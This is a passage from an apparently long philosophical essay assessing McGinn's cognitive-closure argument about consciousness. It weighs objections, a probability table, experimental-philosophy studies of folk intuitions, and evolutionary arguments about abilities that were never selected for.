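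McGinn's second argument survives these counterexamples. Scientists introduce an unobservable property only when they need it to explain their data. Their data about the brain are physical, and physical properties are enough to explain them. For example, electrical charge and chemistry explain why a nerve cell fires, without any mention of experience. So researchers will never need experience, or the property that explains it, to account for what they observe in a brain. Energy and spin fit this pattern, because physicists introduced them to explain physical events.

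The argument is weak in what it counts as data. Researchers who study consciousness record from brains, but they also ask people what they see, and they know from their own experience what it is like to see red. Someone who starts from both the recordings and the experience of red does need something to connect them. McGinn writes that empirical studies of the brain "alone" will not lead to P, which leaves open whether they could lead there when combined with introspection. He would probably say that any concept people formed from the combination would still extend a concept from one side or the other, and could not bridge the two. But that reply relies on the principle of homogeneity, so his stronger argument depends on the weaker one.

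Premise 5 is also in doubt. McGinn grants that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection. He uses this to make sense of a very different kind of mind, perhaps God's, that thinks about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers. But people already combine mathematical concepts with observations, which is how physicists came to understand spin. For premise 5 to hold, McGinn would have to show that no such combination could ever let people understand P, and he does not.

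### Elements and laws

In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn gave another account of the limits of human thought, based on the form of explanations rather than the source of concepts. He called it CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". On this account, people understand a subject by breaking it down into basic elements and finding the rules by which these combine. Chemists explain salt as sodium and chlorine joined in a regular pattern, and linguists explain sentences as words combined according to a grammar. According to McGinn, experiences are not related to parts of the brain in this way. One can list all the nerve cells and their connections without seeing how they could add up to the taste of lemon.

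CALM captures something that many explanations have in common, and it makes the blocking version more precise. But Pérez notes that McGinn himself regards it as highly speculative, and Vlerick objects that some sciences do not fit the pattern. Magnetic fields also seem not to fit. Physicists describe a magnetic field by giving its strength and direction at every point in space, and do not build it out of smaller objects. One could stretch the word "element" to cover points in a field, but then it becomes difficult to say in advance which explanations CALM excludes.

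Pérez also objects that even if people do think this way about physics and grammar, McGinn gives no reason to believe that they cannot think in any other way. And he rests the claim on the nature of the phenomena, saying that conscious states are not the sort of thing that elements and laws could produce. She thinks this is hard to reconcile with his view that there is nothing special about consciousness and that the whole difficulty comes from us.

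The book also connects the limit to evolved faculties. McGinn supposes that people have an inborn understanding of minds, much like their inborn feel for how objects move, and that it supplies concepts such as pain and belief. Its purpose is to help people deal with one another, so they can use these concepts successfully without being able to answer the questions they raise, as the potter did when she told her sister about her hand. Pérez replies that the same is true of our feel for moving objects and our ability to speak. McGinn accepts that physicists and linguists have gone beyond these abilities by developing new concepts. He therefore needs to explain why people could not do the same for the mind. The purpose of the faculty does not explain this, since none of the three faculties evolved for doing science.

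### Understanding a question without its answer

Some of McGinn's critics hold that if people can ask how brains produce experience, they must be capable of understanding the answer. McGinn had illustrated closure with monkeys, which presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Dennett replied that monkeys are not baffled by electrons "even a little bit", because they cannot understand the questions either. Because people do understand the questions about consciousness, Dennett asked for an actual example of a creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

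The philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned this point into a general principle in 2003. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, explains it with the question "What is John's weight?" Someone who understands the question knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer, even if it is wrong, and that "yes" is not. Kriegel thinks the range of possible answers makes it that question rather than another, and that the same is true of problems and their possible solutions. If people could not conceive of any possible solution to the hard problem, they could not fully distinguish it from other problems, and so would not fully understand it.

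McGinn's paper already contained a reply, based on an imaginary kind of mind. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that every idea is a copy of something a person has perceived or felt. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that minds like this could exist, and he calls them Humean minds. A Humean mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises when the gas gets hotter, and wonder why. The answer involves molecules, which it could never perceive and so could never think about. If it were reasonably intelligent and curious, the physical world would puzzle it forever. McGinn suggests that we are in the same position with consciousness.

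Dennett can fairly object that this creature is invented. McGinn also mentions children, who can often see a problem before they can understand its solution, but their limitation is temporary. Still, the kind of example Dennett asks for would be hard to find even if closure were common. Only humans are known to ask questions of this kind, and nobody can check what humans are missing the way we can with the rats in the maze.

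Kriegel's principle works best for questions whose answers have a familiar form, such as a number of pounds, but questions about how something happens are often different. In 1700 a parent could ask how children come to resemble their parents without having any concept of a molecule that stores information. The parent knew in a loose sense what would count as an answer, since something must pass from parents to child and produce the likeness. In the same loose sense, people know that an explanation of consciousness would be something about the brain that makes it clear why the brain's activity feels like anything. That seems to be enough to understand the question, but it doesn't guarantee that they can find or understand the answer. If Kriegel demands more than this, then the parent in 1700 did not understand the question about children, which is hard to believe. Demircioğlu also argues,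 in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, that Kriegel's case is unconvincing. Bevandić agrees with Demircioğlu but rejects McGinn's conclusion for other reasons.

Dennett directs another version of the objection at Chomsky and Fodor, who have both celebrated people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why those wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution. But understanding a sentence takes more than knowing its grammar. If the solution includes a word for P, and people cannot form the concept of P, they could read the sentence aloud without knowing what it means.

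### What a long failure is worth

If the premises about concept formation are shaky, much of the remaining support for McGinn's conclusion comes from the long record of failure that Pinker also cited, which McGinn calls "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In his 1993 book, he describes a pattern in the failures. Philosophers reduce consciousness to something manageable, accept it as a brute fact, appeal to something magical, or deny that it exists. Each response turns out to be hard to accept, so people move on to the next.

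Optimists can also point to past successes. Pérez notes that questions about the basic constituents of matter and the early history of the universe once belonged to philosophy and now have scientific answers. In his London Review of Books piece, Fodor writes that pessimists infer more failure from past failure, while optimists reply that problems that looked hopeless have suddenly become solvable when somebody had a good idea.

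A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much the record should count. Suppose that, before looking at the history, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human minds are closed to the explanation of consciousness, a 60% chance that people can find it, and a 20% chance that there is nothing to find, because the connection is a brute fact or the question is confused. If human minds are closed to the explanation, or if there is none, the problem would certainly still be unsolved today. If people can find the explanation, the chance that they would not have found it yet depends on how hard the problem is.

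Say that this chance is 50%. Then the overall probability of finding the problem unsolved is 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) + 0.2, or 0.7, and the probability of closure rises from 20% to 0.2 divided by 0.7, which is about 29%. Other assumptions give other results, rounded here to the nearest whole number:

| Chance that a solvable problem would still be unsolved | Closed to us | Solvable | Nothing to find |
|---|---|---|---|
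| 90% | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| 50% | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 10% | 43% | 13% | 43% |

With these starting estimates, the probability of closure can never exceed 50%, however long people fail to explain consciousness. Continued failure is evidence against the view that people can solve the problem, but it is equally likely whether an explanation is out of reach or does not exist. To favour closure over the view that no explanation exists, McGinn needs his argument that P must exist.

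The table also shows how much depends on the first column. If a hundred people had each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 37% chance that all of them failed, and the record would be quite informative. But the attempts were not independent. If people needed brain science to make a start, all the attempts before it were bound to fail, and we learn very little from them. McGinn would point out that neuroscience has not obviously helped. He wrote in 1989 that the processes researchers had discovered in the brain seemed no nearer to consciousness than what one can see by looking at the brain. This makes the failure more informative than it would be if the brain were still unexplored, but it would be stronger evidence if solvable problems always looked more solvable as research went on.

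### A small problem of the wrong type

Some versions of the evolutionary argument rest on the idea that natural selection builds no more brainpower than survival and reproduction require, which implies that people have too little to understand consciousness. McGinn writes instead that the problem will defeat our descendants however large their frontal lobes become, so long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. A Humean mind, which can form concepts only of what it can perceive, would get no closer to the concept of a molecule by remembering more of what it had seen.

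McGinn distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others cannot, as with arithmetic, which people can do but armadillos cannot. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. If there could be minds that form their concepts without relying on perception or introspection, the problem of consciousness is only relatively closed. He left the matter open in 1989, but said he would not be surprised if the closure were absolute.

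McGinn also argues that the problem is probably not a complicated one. Consciousness appeared early in evolutionary history and exists throughout the animal kingdom, whereas language came late and only in one species. The theory that explains consciousness is therefore very likely simpler than theories people have already worked out. If people still cannot find it, the reason must be the type of problem and not its size. McGinn has since made this argument more explicit, according to Kuhn's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026. He holds that simple things evolve more easily than complex ones, as bacteria evolved more easily than baboons, and that language is therefore objectively a harder problem than consciousness, even though people find language easier.

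But a trait's early evolution is not a reliable sign that it is simple. Photosynthesis involves very intricate chemistry, yet bacteria were using sunlight to split water more than two billion years ago. Natural selection can build a complicated mechanism in a simple organism if each step benefits the organism. McGinn also assumes that consciousness is old and widespread. This is plausible for pain, but without a theory of consciousness nobody can be sure which animals are conscious. The same difficulty arose with Levine's aliens, whose nervous systems are made of valves.

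The claim that the problem is simple does matter to McGinn's larger aim. He answers the question in his title "No and Yes". In his view, people cannot find the explanation but can stop regarding consciousness as a miracle, because they know that an ordinary explanation exists. In his London Review of Books review, Fodor doubts this comfort. He argues that only explanations we can understand mean much to us, so he could not see the difference between having no explanation and having one that only God understands. That seems too strong, since whether salt consists of sodium and chlorine does not depend on whether anyone can grasp it. But Fodor is right that the comfort depends on how good the reasons for believing in P are.

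McGinn still defends mysterianism, and in *Mysterian News* (McGinn, 2026) he predicts that it will become the orthodox view within twenty to fifty years. In a reply to a reader of that post, he said he would not rule out artificial intelligence solving the mind–body problem, because it lacks the biases of creatures that depend on senses. People might then be unable to understand the solution. This view treats closure as relative, so it is a little more hopeful than his position in 1989.

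McGinn has also changed his explanation of why evolution left people with this limit. In the 1989 paper he thought it possible that being good at understanding matter makes people bad at understanding mind, which resembles Pinker's point about the eagle. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he finds this sort of trade-off unconvincing, since he sees no reason why knowing some things should make an animal worse at knowing others. He prefers the explanation that evolution tends not to provide abilities animals don't need. But he adds in a note that people know many things they don't need to know, as by-products of useful faculties, and that one has to decide case by case which subjects these by-products include. Showing that they don't include consciousness still requires another argument, such as the one from 1989.

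McGinn now gives that earlier argument less support than he once did. He told Kuhn that people dwell on his claim that there is a mystery and ignore the interesting part, which is his account of why it exists. But in his July 2026 essay *Problems of Consciousness*, he calls it "a mystery why it is a mystery". He still suspects that the reason has something to do with the senses and the rules of inference people use, but he says that we lack a clear explanation. He also describes the difficulty as "a bug in the human cognitive system". Psychologists can study whether people's bafflement about consciousness comes from the way their minds work, even if nobody ever finds P.

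## Experiments on whether the puzzle is built into human psychology

If bafflement about consciousness comes from a bug in human thinking, as McGinn now suspects, people who have never read philosophy should have the bug too. The blocking version of the evolutionary argument depends on this, because its third premise concerns the ways of thinking that selection gave to humans in general. If only people with a Western philosophical education found consciousness puzzling, their education would be a more likely cause than natural selection.

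In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asked why people think consciousness is hard to explain. He tentatively assumed that most people do think so, but noted that psychologists had hardly tested this. They have tested it more since, with conflicting results. Some researchers trace the puzzle to assumptions about minds and bodies that almost everyone makes, while others report that most people don't find consciousness especially puzzling.

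### Mary and the red rose

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black and white room. Then she leaves the room and sees a red rose. Most philosophers feel that she learns something new, and some conclude that the physical facts leave something out.

The psychologist Iris Berent suspects that this reaction comes from two ordinary assumptions about people. One is intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies, and of knowledge and beliefs as especially immaterial. The other is essentialism, the belief that living things have an inborn essence in their bodies. Seeing happens in the eyes, so a change in what Mary can see feels like a change in Mary herself. Her textbook knowledge feels less bodily and so less a part of her. On this account, her first sight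 of red seems momentous because it seems more physical than what she knew before.

Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tested this idea on 30 English-speaking adults recruited online and included 25 of them in the analysis. Participants read about Mary and about Jack, a billiards champion who takes a crash course in physics and learns the laws behind his shots. They rated how transformative each experience was, from 1 to 7, and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. On average, they rated Mary's first sight of red as transformative and Jack's new knowledge as not transformative. They also thought seeing red was more likely to show up in Mary's brain than her expertise.

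Billiards and colour differ in many ways, so Berent ran a second experiment in which she replaced Jack with Susan, a painter of red roses who mixes colours by instinct and then studies the science of colour. The results from 57 people were much the same. In a third experiment, 29 people compared Mary seeing the rose clearly with Mary seeing it in a flash too brief for her to notice. They thought seeing it consciously was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain.

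Berent repeated this comparison with 56 people and got the same result. She also asked them which of a person's traits would appear in an exact replica of their body, and which would continue in an afterlife. They thought knowledge and beliefs were less likely than other traits to appear in the replica and more likely to survive death. People with stronger dualist intuitions tended to find Mary's experience more transformative. In a later paper, *Consciousness isn't "hard"* (2024), Berent concludes that the intuitions behind the hard problem are linked to psychological biases, so they can't be trusted to show what consciousness is.

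These experiments test the hard problem less directly than that conclusion suggests. Chalmers accepts that experiences go with events in the brain, but says this match does not explain them. Participants who expect seeing red to show up in a brain scan therefore agree with him. Berent assumes that if experience were non-physical and people could sense this, they would find Mary's experience transformative because it seemed non-physical. She acknowledges that this assumption goes beyond what Chalmers wrote. She also asked participants whether the experience was transformative, not whether a scan could explain it. Someone might call having a child transformative without finding it mysterious.

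Still, intuitive dualism is a reasonable candidate for an evolved bias. Berent cites studies that found it in children and adults, and in small-scale societies and Western countries. Forstmann and Burgmer, in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, mention research suggesting that dualist beliefs are a by-product of people's ability to work out what others think and feel, which natural selection would obviously favour in a social species. But the evidence from other cultures mostly concerns how people think about bodies, souls and death, and a person can believe that the dead still love their children without having any opinion on whether brains could explain love.

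### What people think science could explain

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked 317 people online how far they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena, from falling in love to reaching for objects. Each participant also rated the phenomena for one of six features, such as complexity or whether the phenomenon involves a feeling that only the person who has it can know.

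People had less confidence in science the more private they thought a phenomenon was. Across the 46 items, the correlation between privacy and confidence in science was −0.67, while the correlation for complexity was close to zero (−0.06). In a follow-up with 218 people, the best predictor of doubt was the belief that an outside observer could guess, but never truly know, that someone was experiencing a phenomenon. Ratings of whether there was "a 'feeling' of what it is like" added nothing to this prediction, but the two ratings were so highly correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

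This is a lot like McGinn's view that the problem of consciousness is the wrong type for human minds, not too large for them. People who have probably never read him have a similar reason to doubt science, that they know their own experiences in a way no observer can. Gottlieb and Lombrozo repeated the study with 92 phenomena, first on another 317 people online and then on 299 students in Berkeley, who had taken four psychology courses on average. The pattern was similar in both groups, and students who had taken more courses were no more or less confident in science. This is only weak evidence that the doubts don't come from education, because all the students attended one American university and a few psychology courses provide little education in the science of consciousness.

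But the participants were not very doubtful overall. The average rating in both groups was about 4.8 out of 7, on the side of agreeing that science could explain these phenomena. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, point out that this was true of the vast majority of the items. Gottlieb and Lombrozo therefore found which phenomena people doubt *more*, not that people think any of them is beyond science. Some of the doubts may also have nothing to do with the hard problem. Someone who thinks that science will never fully explain falling in love might be wondering why people fall for the people they do.

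### Thinking about people and thinking about objects

In 2013 the neuroscientist Anthony Jack and his colleagues reported in *NeuroImage* what looks more like an obstacle in the brain itself. They scanned 45 students who were answering questions about short texts and video clips. Some questions were about what a person thought or felt, and others about how physical objects would behave. Thinking about people raised activity in one network of brain areas and pushed activity in another below its resting level. Thinking about objects did the reverse.

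Jack and the philosopher Philip Robbins had already suggested, in 2006, that the explanatory gap comes from how the brain is organised. A neuroscientist who thinks of C-fibres as a mechanism may be suppressing the brain areas she would use to think about how the pain feels. If so, nobody can hold both thoughts fully in mind at once, which might be why thinking about the mechanism never seems to explain the feeling. This would be a neural version of McGinn's claim that neither introspection nor perception of the brain reveals how the brain produces consciousness.

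However, people can combine the results of two tasks even if they can't do both at once. A driver can't study a road map and watch the traffic at the same moment, but the map still helps her get home. The students switched between questions about people and questions about objects in a single session. Scientists also work out explanations over years, on paper and with colleagues, so they don't need to keep every part of an explanation in mind at once.

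The experiment also didn't ask the students to relate a brain to an experience, the task that matters most here, so the scans don't show what happens when someone tries. And since the students were adults, the scans can't show whether the separation between the networks is inborn or develops as people learn to deal with people and objects.

The functions of some areas in the "people" network are still uncertain. One of them, the right temporoparietal junction, lies above and behind the right ear. It becomes active when people think about what others believe, but also when something makes them shift their attention. *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, a 2013 review, describes one study that found no difference between the locations of the two kinds of activity and another that found separate peaks. If the same patch of brain is involved in both, activity there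 is a less reliable sign that a person is using a special way of understanding minds.

### People who see no problem

Sytsma and Ozdemir conclude the opposite from their own work. They argue that most people don't think there is a hard problem because they lack the concept of experience it depends on. Their study extended one that Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published in 2010. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma and Machery explain that philosophers often treat the existence of experience as obvious to anyone who has seen red or felt pain. If it is obvious, they reasoned, ordinary people should classify seeing red and feeling pain the way philosophers do.

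*Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa 2022) describes an experiment about Jimmy, a simple robot that does not look human. Jimmy has to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In one version of the story, Jimmy succeeds. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy doesn't try to move the box again. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from "clearly no" to "clearly yes". Philosophers said that Jimmy did neither. Non-philosophers also denied that Jimmy felt pain, but they tended to say that it saw red.

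Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to do either, but ordinary people apparently did not. Sytsma later suggested that they think of colours as belonging to objects and of pains as belonging to damaged parts of the body. On this view, a potter who hurt her hand would say that the pain was in her hand, and a robot with a camera could detect the colour of a box because the colour is on the box.

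The result itself seems solid. When a project repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, including this one, non-philosophers were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Ozdemir then tested people from more than one culture and added questions about whether Jimmy was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". People still attributed the experience of red to the robot, but not the experience of pain.

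It is much less clear what the result means. People readily say that a car's camera "sees" a pedestrian, and participants may have meant only that Jimmy could detect the colour. Sytsma and Ozdemir used the word "experiencing" to avoid this problem. But Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, found that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge and public events, as when an employer asks for two years' experience. This counts against the claim they were testing, that "experience" is the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. It also counts against Sytsma and Ozdemir's 2019 design, because asking whether a robot experienced red may not have prompted participants to think about what red is like.

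Wyrwa adds that testing two states is not enough. To show that people lack the concept of experience, researchers would have to test the whole range of states that philosophers count as experiences, such as tastes, sounds and emotions, along with mental states that have no feel. Wyrwa concludes that the question remains open, which seems right. Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, goes much further, arguing that if so few people have these intuitions, philosophers need another reason to believe that phenomenal consciousness exists. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments about a robot and some coloured boxes.

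The philosopher Rodrigo Díaz avoided this dispute by assuming that people have the concept and asking them whether brain activity explains pain. For his 2021 paper *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, he gave 58 people online a story in which neuroscientists find that every pain involves activity in a particular part of the brain, and that its location determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a story about chemists who find that water is H2O. Levine made the same kind of comparison, and philosophers expect people to see a difference between the two cases. But 81% of the participants agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. Their ratings for water were not significantly different.

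To test whether the story had pushed people towards agreeing, Díaz gave another 64 people all, part or none of it. The amount they read made no significant difference, and about four in five still agreed that brain activity explains pain. This time, though, they agreed somewhat more strongly about water.

Díaz then changed the story to make the puzzle easier to notice. He described pain as subjective and brain activity as objective, and added that people had debated the relationship for centuries and that the two might be different things that go together. Of 60 new participants, only 47% agreed that the brain activity fully explains pain, and 57% agreed that pain is just brain activity. About half of those who gave reasons for disagreeing had doubts about the current state of the science. Only 15 people, a quarter of all participants, gave an answer suggesting that pain is something more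 than brain activity. This fraction is rough because the independent coders did not agree very well on how to classify the answers.

In the last study, 119 people rated statements on both sides of the question. On a scale where 7 meant seeing a deep problem, the average was 3.8, just below the midpoint. People who thought the research in the story was good or complete were less likely to see a problem. Díaz infers that people who see a problem are reacting to weak science and not to anything about consciousness.

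That inference is shaky, because someone who thinks that no brain activity could explain pain will naturally think that a study presented as explaining it is poor or incomplete. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether a habit of looking inward accounted for the link, and found it did not. But the questionnaire measured this habit with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential". People can agree with that without having paid attention to what a pain is like. Díaz also notes that he studied only pain, and that it isn't clear what participants meant by "fully explained".

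### How firm the intuitions are

The two groups of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that people doubt science more about private experiences, and Díaz's second study found that people accept the explanation of water more readily than that of pain. In both cases, most people still accepted that science could explain the experience. Both results fit a mild tendency to treat experience as a special case.

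Recent surveys suggest that people's opinions are also mixed. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) compares people's answers to the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to think of consciousness as non-physical. Religious teaching might produce this intuition, or people who already have it might find the teaching easier to believe.

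In December 2025, Forstmann and Burgmer published four studies in which 1,074 people rated 24 statements representing eight philosophical views of the mind. The views with the most support included interactionism, the view that mind and body are separate things that affect each other, and non-reductive physicalism, the view that the mind depends on the body but is not reducible to it. These two views contradict each other. Forstmann and Burgmer had earlier found that many people who agree with dualist statements also agree with physicalist ones.

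If selection had given everyone a firm conviction that brains cannot explain experience, we would expect more consistent answers. A few sentences about a centuries-old debate seem to have moved about a third of Díaz's participants from accepting that brain activity explains pain to rejecting it, although he compared different groups of people rather than the same people before and after. By contrast, the Moon looks larger near the horizon to almost everyone, whatever they have read about it beforehand.

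A mysterian could reply that people notice the puzzle only after some thought. Díaz quotes Chalmers as attributing the tendency to see a problem to most people, "at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures". Díaz found no sign that reflective people see more of a problem. But he measured reflection with trick questions, such as which place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place (the answer is second). Someone can do well on these without having thought much about pain.

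Comparing philosophers with other people doesn't settle the matter either. Philosophers' training may have taught them to notice a problem that anyone could notice, or it may have taught them a theory that makes them see one. To find out which, researchers could follow students from different cultures before and after they first encounter the hard problem, and check whether they come to find it puzzling without being told that they should.

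### Being puzzled and being unable to explain

Even if everyone found consciousness baffling, someone might still be able to explain it. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, and the proof takes a few lines, but many people still feel that it should make no difference. A true theory of consciousness might similarly give people representational access without imaginative understanding.

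Conversely, people can fail to be puzzled by things they cannot explain. Few people have wondered why ice is slippery, though scientists have argued about it for well over a century. So Díaz's results do not count against McGinn's view. Most of the participants agreed that activity in one part of the brain fully explains pain, but the story they had read did not say why activity there should hurt. If asked, they could not have explained this any better than neuroscientists can.

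Díaz's results do count against a different claim, that human nature makes the hard problem obvious to everyone. Berent's results, if they hold up, would weaken the evidence that McGinn draws from readers' bafflement when they try to imagine a solution. If intuitive dualism would baffle people whether or not they could find an explanation, their bafflement is little evidence about whether they could. But Berent's results would not show that people can find one, because they could have this bias and also lack the ability.

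Of these experiments, only the brain scans concern what people can do, rather than what they think or feel about consciousness. People might get around the limit the scans suggest by alternating between two ways of thinking and writing down the results. The experiments don't rule out that selection built an obstacle into human minds, but whether it would be permanent depends on how far people can go beyond the ways of thinking that came naturally to their ancestors.

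## Abilities that were never selected for

No human ancestor needed to know that a massive object such as the Earth curves space and time, but engineers need to know it now because satellite navigation depends on it. Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles, has even less to do with finding food or avoiding predators, yet physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions, although our ancestors only had to find their way around in three.

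If people lacked every ability that selection never favoured, they could do none of this. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and predict what humans will be able to understand. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, and that no human has travelled near the speed of light or spent time close to a very massive object. They conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time as long as human biology stays the same. Human biology has changed very little since then, yet people now understand curved space-time.

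The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can't have an ability that wasn't selected for, but a weaker one to the long-odds version of the evolutionary argument, which allows for exceptions and for failures that nobody can list. So it matters how people became able to do physics, and whether they could come to explain consciousness in the same way.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, found abilities like these so hard to explain that he decided natural selection could not have produced the human mind. He argued in an 1870 book that law, science and even chess demand complicated reasoning. He thought that hunter-gatherers had little use for such reasoning and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, yet he considered their brains almost as good as a philosopher's. He wrote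 that selection fits a species to its wants, "never beyond those wants", and concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

Wallace and the mysterian who argues from evolution both assume that selection gives a species no more ability than it needs. Wallace saw that people had more, and inferred that something besides selection was at work. The mysterian accepts selection as the explanation, and infers that people probably don't have more. The human ability to do physics is a problem for this inference, just as the ability to play chess was for Wallace's theory of the brain.

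Steven Pinker's remarks about thrift had relied on a similar assumption, but in *The cognitive niche* (2010) he offers a way out of the puzzle, arguing that foraging takes far more intelligence than Wallace supposed. Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison, which other species can usually overcome only by evolving too, over many generations. People can overcome them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in burrows with several entrances. They identify an active burrow by the insects around it, blow smoke inside, and seal the other entrances where smoke comes out. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened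 at the surface for the knot. He pulled the vine out and laid it along the ground to mark the distance, and they dug up the armadillo on the next try.

Pinker also explains how people came to apply this practical intelligence to abstract subjects. They talk about abstract matters in words for space and force. People say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance goes to an heir and that a meeting goes from three o'clock to four. Pinker thinks these expressions are useful because some of the logic of space also applies to abstract things. If a stone moves, it is now in a place where it was not before, and if Michael gives Lisa a book, she now owns a book she did not own before. Similarly, a push and an abstract cause both produce changes that would not have happened without them. According to Pinker, this gives people the basic elements of science, which are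 variables that take different values and causes that change them.

People can then combine these elements, as they combine words. If a speaker has about ten choices at each position in a twenty-word sentence, there are about 10<sup>20</sup> possible sentences. A mind that can build new thoughts from old ones is not limited to the thoughts its ancestors found useful.

Some of Pinker's evidence comes from children, who extend spatial words in ways they cannot have copied from adults. One asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Other evidence comes from experiments in which a simple spatial task interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. These findings show that the mind connects space with more abstract subjects, but they are much less direct evidence about how anyone came up with relativity. Pinker's account also fits the fact that people find science hard, which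 would be odd if they had a ready-made gift for it. In most times and places, people have counted exactly only as far as two, and untrained people's ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's.

If Pinker is right that science is a by-product of abilities that foragers needed, the argument from thrift cannot rule out that the ability to explain consciousness is also a by-product.

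A mysterian can accept nearly all of this, however. Pinker's route to abstract thought starts from space and force, and McGinn argues that concepts extended from what people perceive in space will never explain the link between brain and experience. Pinker had bet on mysterianism three years before he published this paper. In it, he says that students of neuroscience have to learn to think of the mind as an organ and as a collection of neurons. That is a fair description of how scientists came to understand much about memory and vision, but someone who already thinks of the mind this way can still ask why the neurons' activity feels like anything.

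### The cat, the crane and the colour-blind man

Vlerick replies to Fodor that a limit on how people represent things need not limit which things they can represent. This reply depends on the distinction between a thing and a way of representing it. English and French speakers use different words to say that a cat is on a mat, but they are talking about the same cat. Vlerick also imagines two creatures that locate points on a surface. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the surface into frames, then keeps dividing those into smaller frames until it reaches the point. Even if the second creature could never learn to use coordinates, it could find any point as precisely as the first. In the same way, alien scientists might have theories that no human could follow, while humans might have different theories of the same facts.

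This is a good reply to the claim that any limit on thinking must hide part of the world. But it does not guarantee that people have a substitute for every representation they lack. Rats in the prime-number maze have no way of representing primes. Consciousness is also an awkward case for Vlerick's distinction, because the thing that needs explaining is itself a way of representing the world. In one of his examples, a bat locates a fly by sonar and a frog locates it by sight. Both succeed, but a theory of the bat's experience would have to explain the difference that Vlerick sets aside.

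Vlerick also objects that mysterians judge the mind without its tools. McGinn compared mental abilities to physical ones, writing that people walk easily, swim with effort and should not even attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that people fly in aeroplanes. He says judging human knowledge by inborn ability is like judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) lists three kinds of aid to thought: other people, including earlier generations; tools such as language, logic and mathematics; and devices such as writing, telescopes and computers.

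McGinn could reply that consciousness is the wrong type of problem for human minds, so more memory and faster calculation will not help. Vlerick expects this reply and answers that aids can change how people reason as well as how much reasoning they can do. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Someone who believed Kant could have concluded that humans were unable to conceive of relativity, but Einstein did so with the help of mathematics and other people's observations.

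Relativity is the best example for Vlerick's purposes, because it replaced a way of thinking that seemed built in. He also discusses a colour-blind man who can pick out red things because his wife tells him which they are. But like the scientist who was born blind, the man does not know what red looks like, and McGinn would say that explaining consciousness requires that kind of knowledge.

### Having a true theory without grasping it

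People can work out facts about objects they cannot picture, such as a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Sliding a square upwards traces out a cube. The square has four edges at the start and four at the finish, and its four corners trace out four more, which makes twelve. Sliding a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, traces out a tesseract. The cube has twelve edges at the start and twelve at the finish, and its eight corners trace out eight more, which makes 32. People can count these edges even though nobody can point in the fourth direction.

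Vlerick and Boudry, who in 2017 called imaginative understanding psychological understanding, point out that it can come apart from representational access in either direction. That leaves four situations people could be in:

| | A theory makes intuitive sense to people | The true theory does not make intuitive sense to people |
|---|---|---|
| **People can reach the true theory** | They have the truth and grasp it, as with the Earth's orbit | They have the truth without grasping it, as may be the case with quantum mechanics |
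| **People cannot reach the true theory** | They grasp a false theory, like the philosophers who McGinn thinks have fooled themselves about consciousness | They have neither, which is how McGinn sees the mind–body problem |

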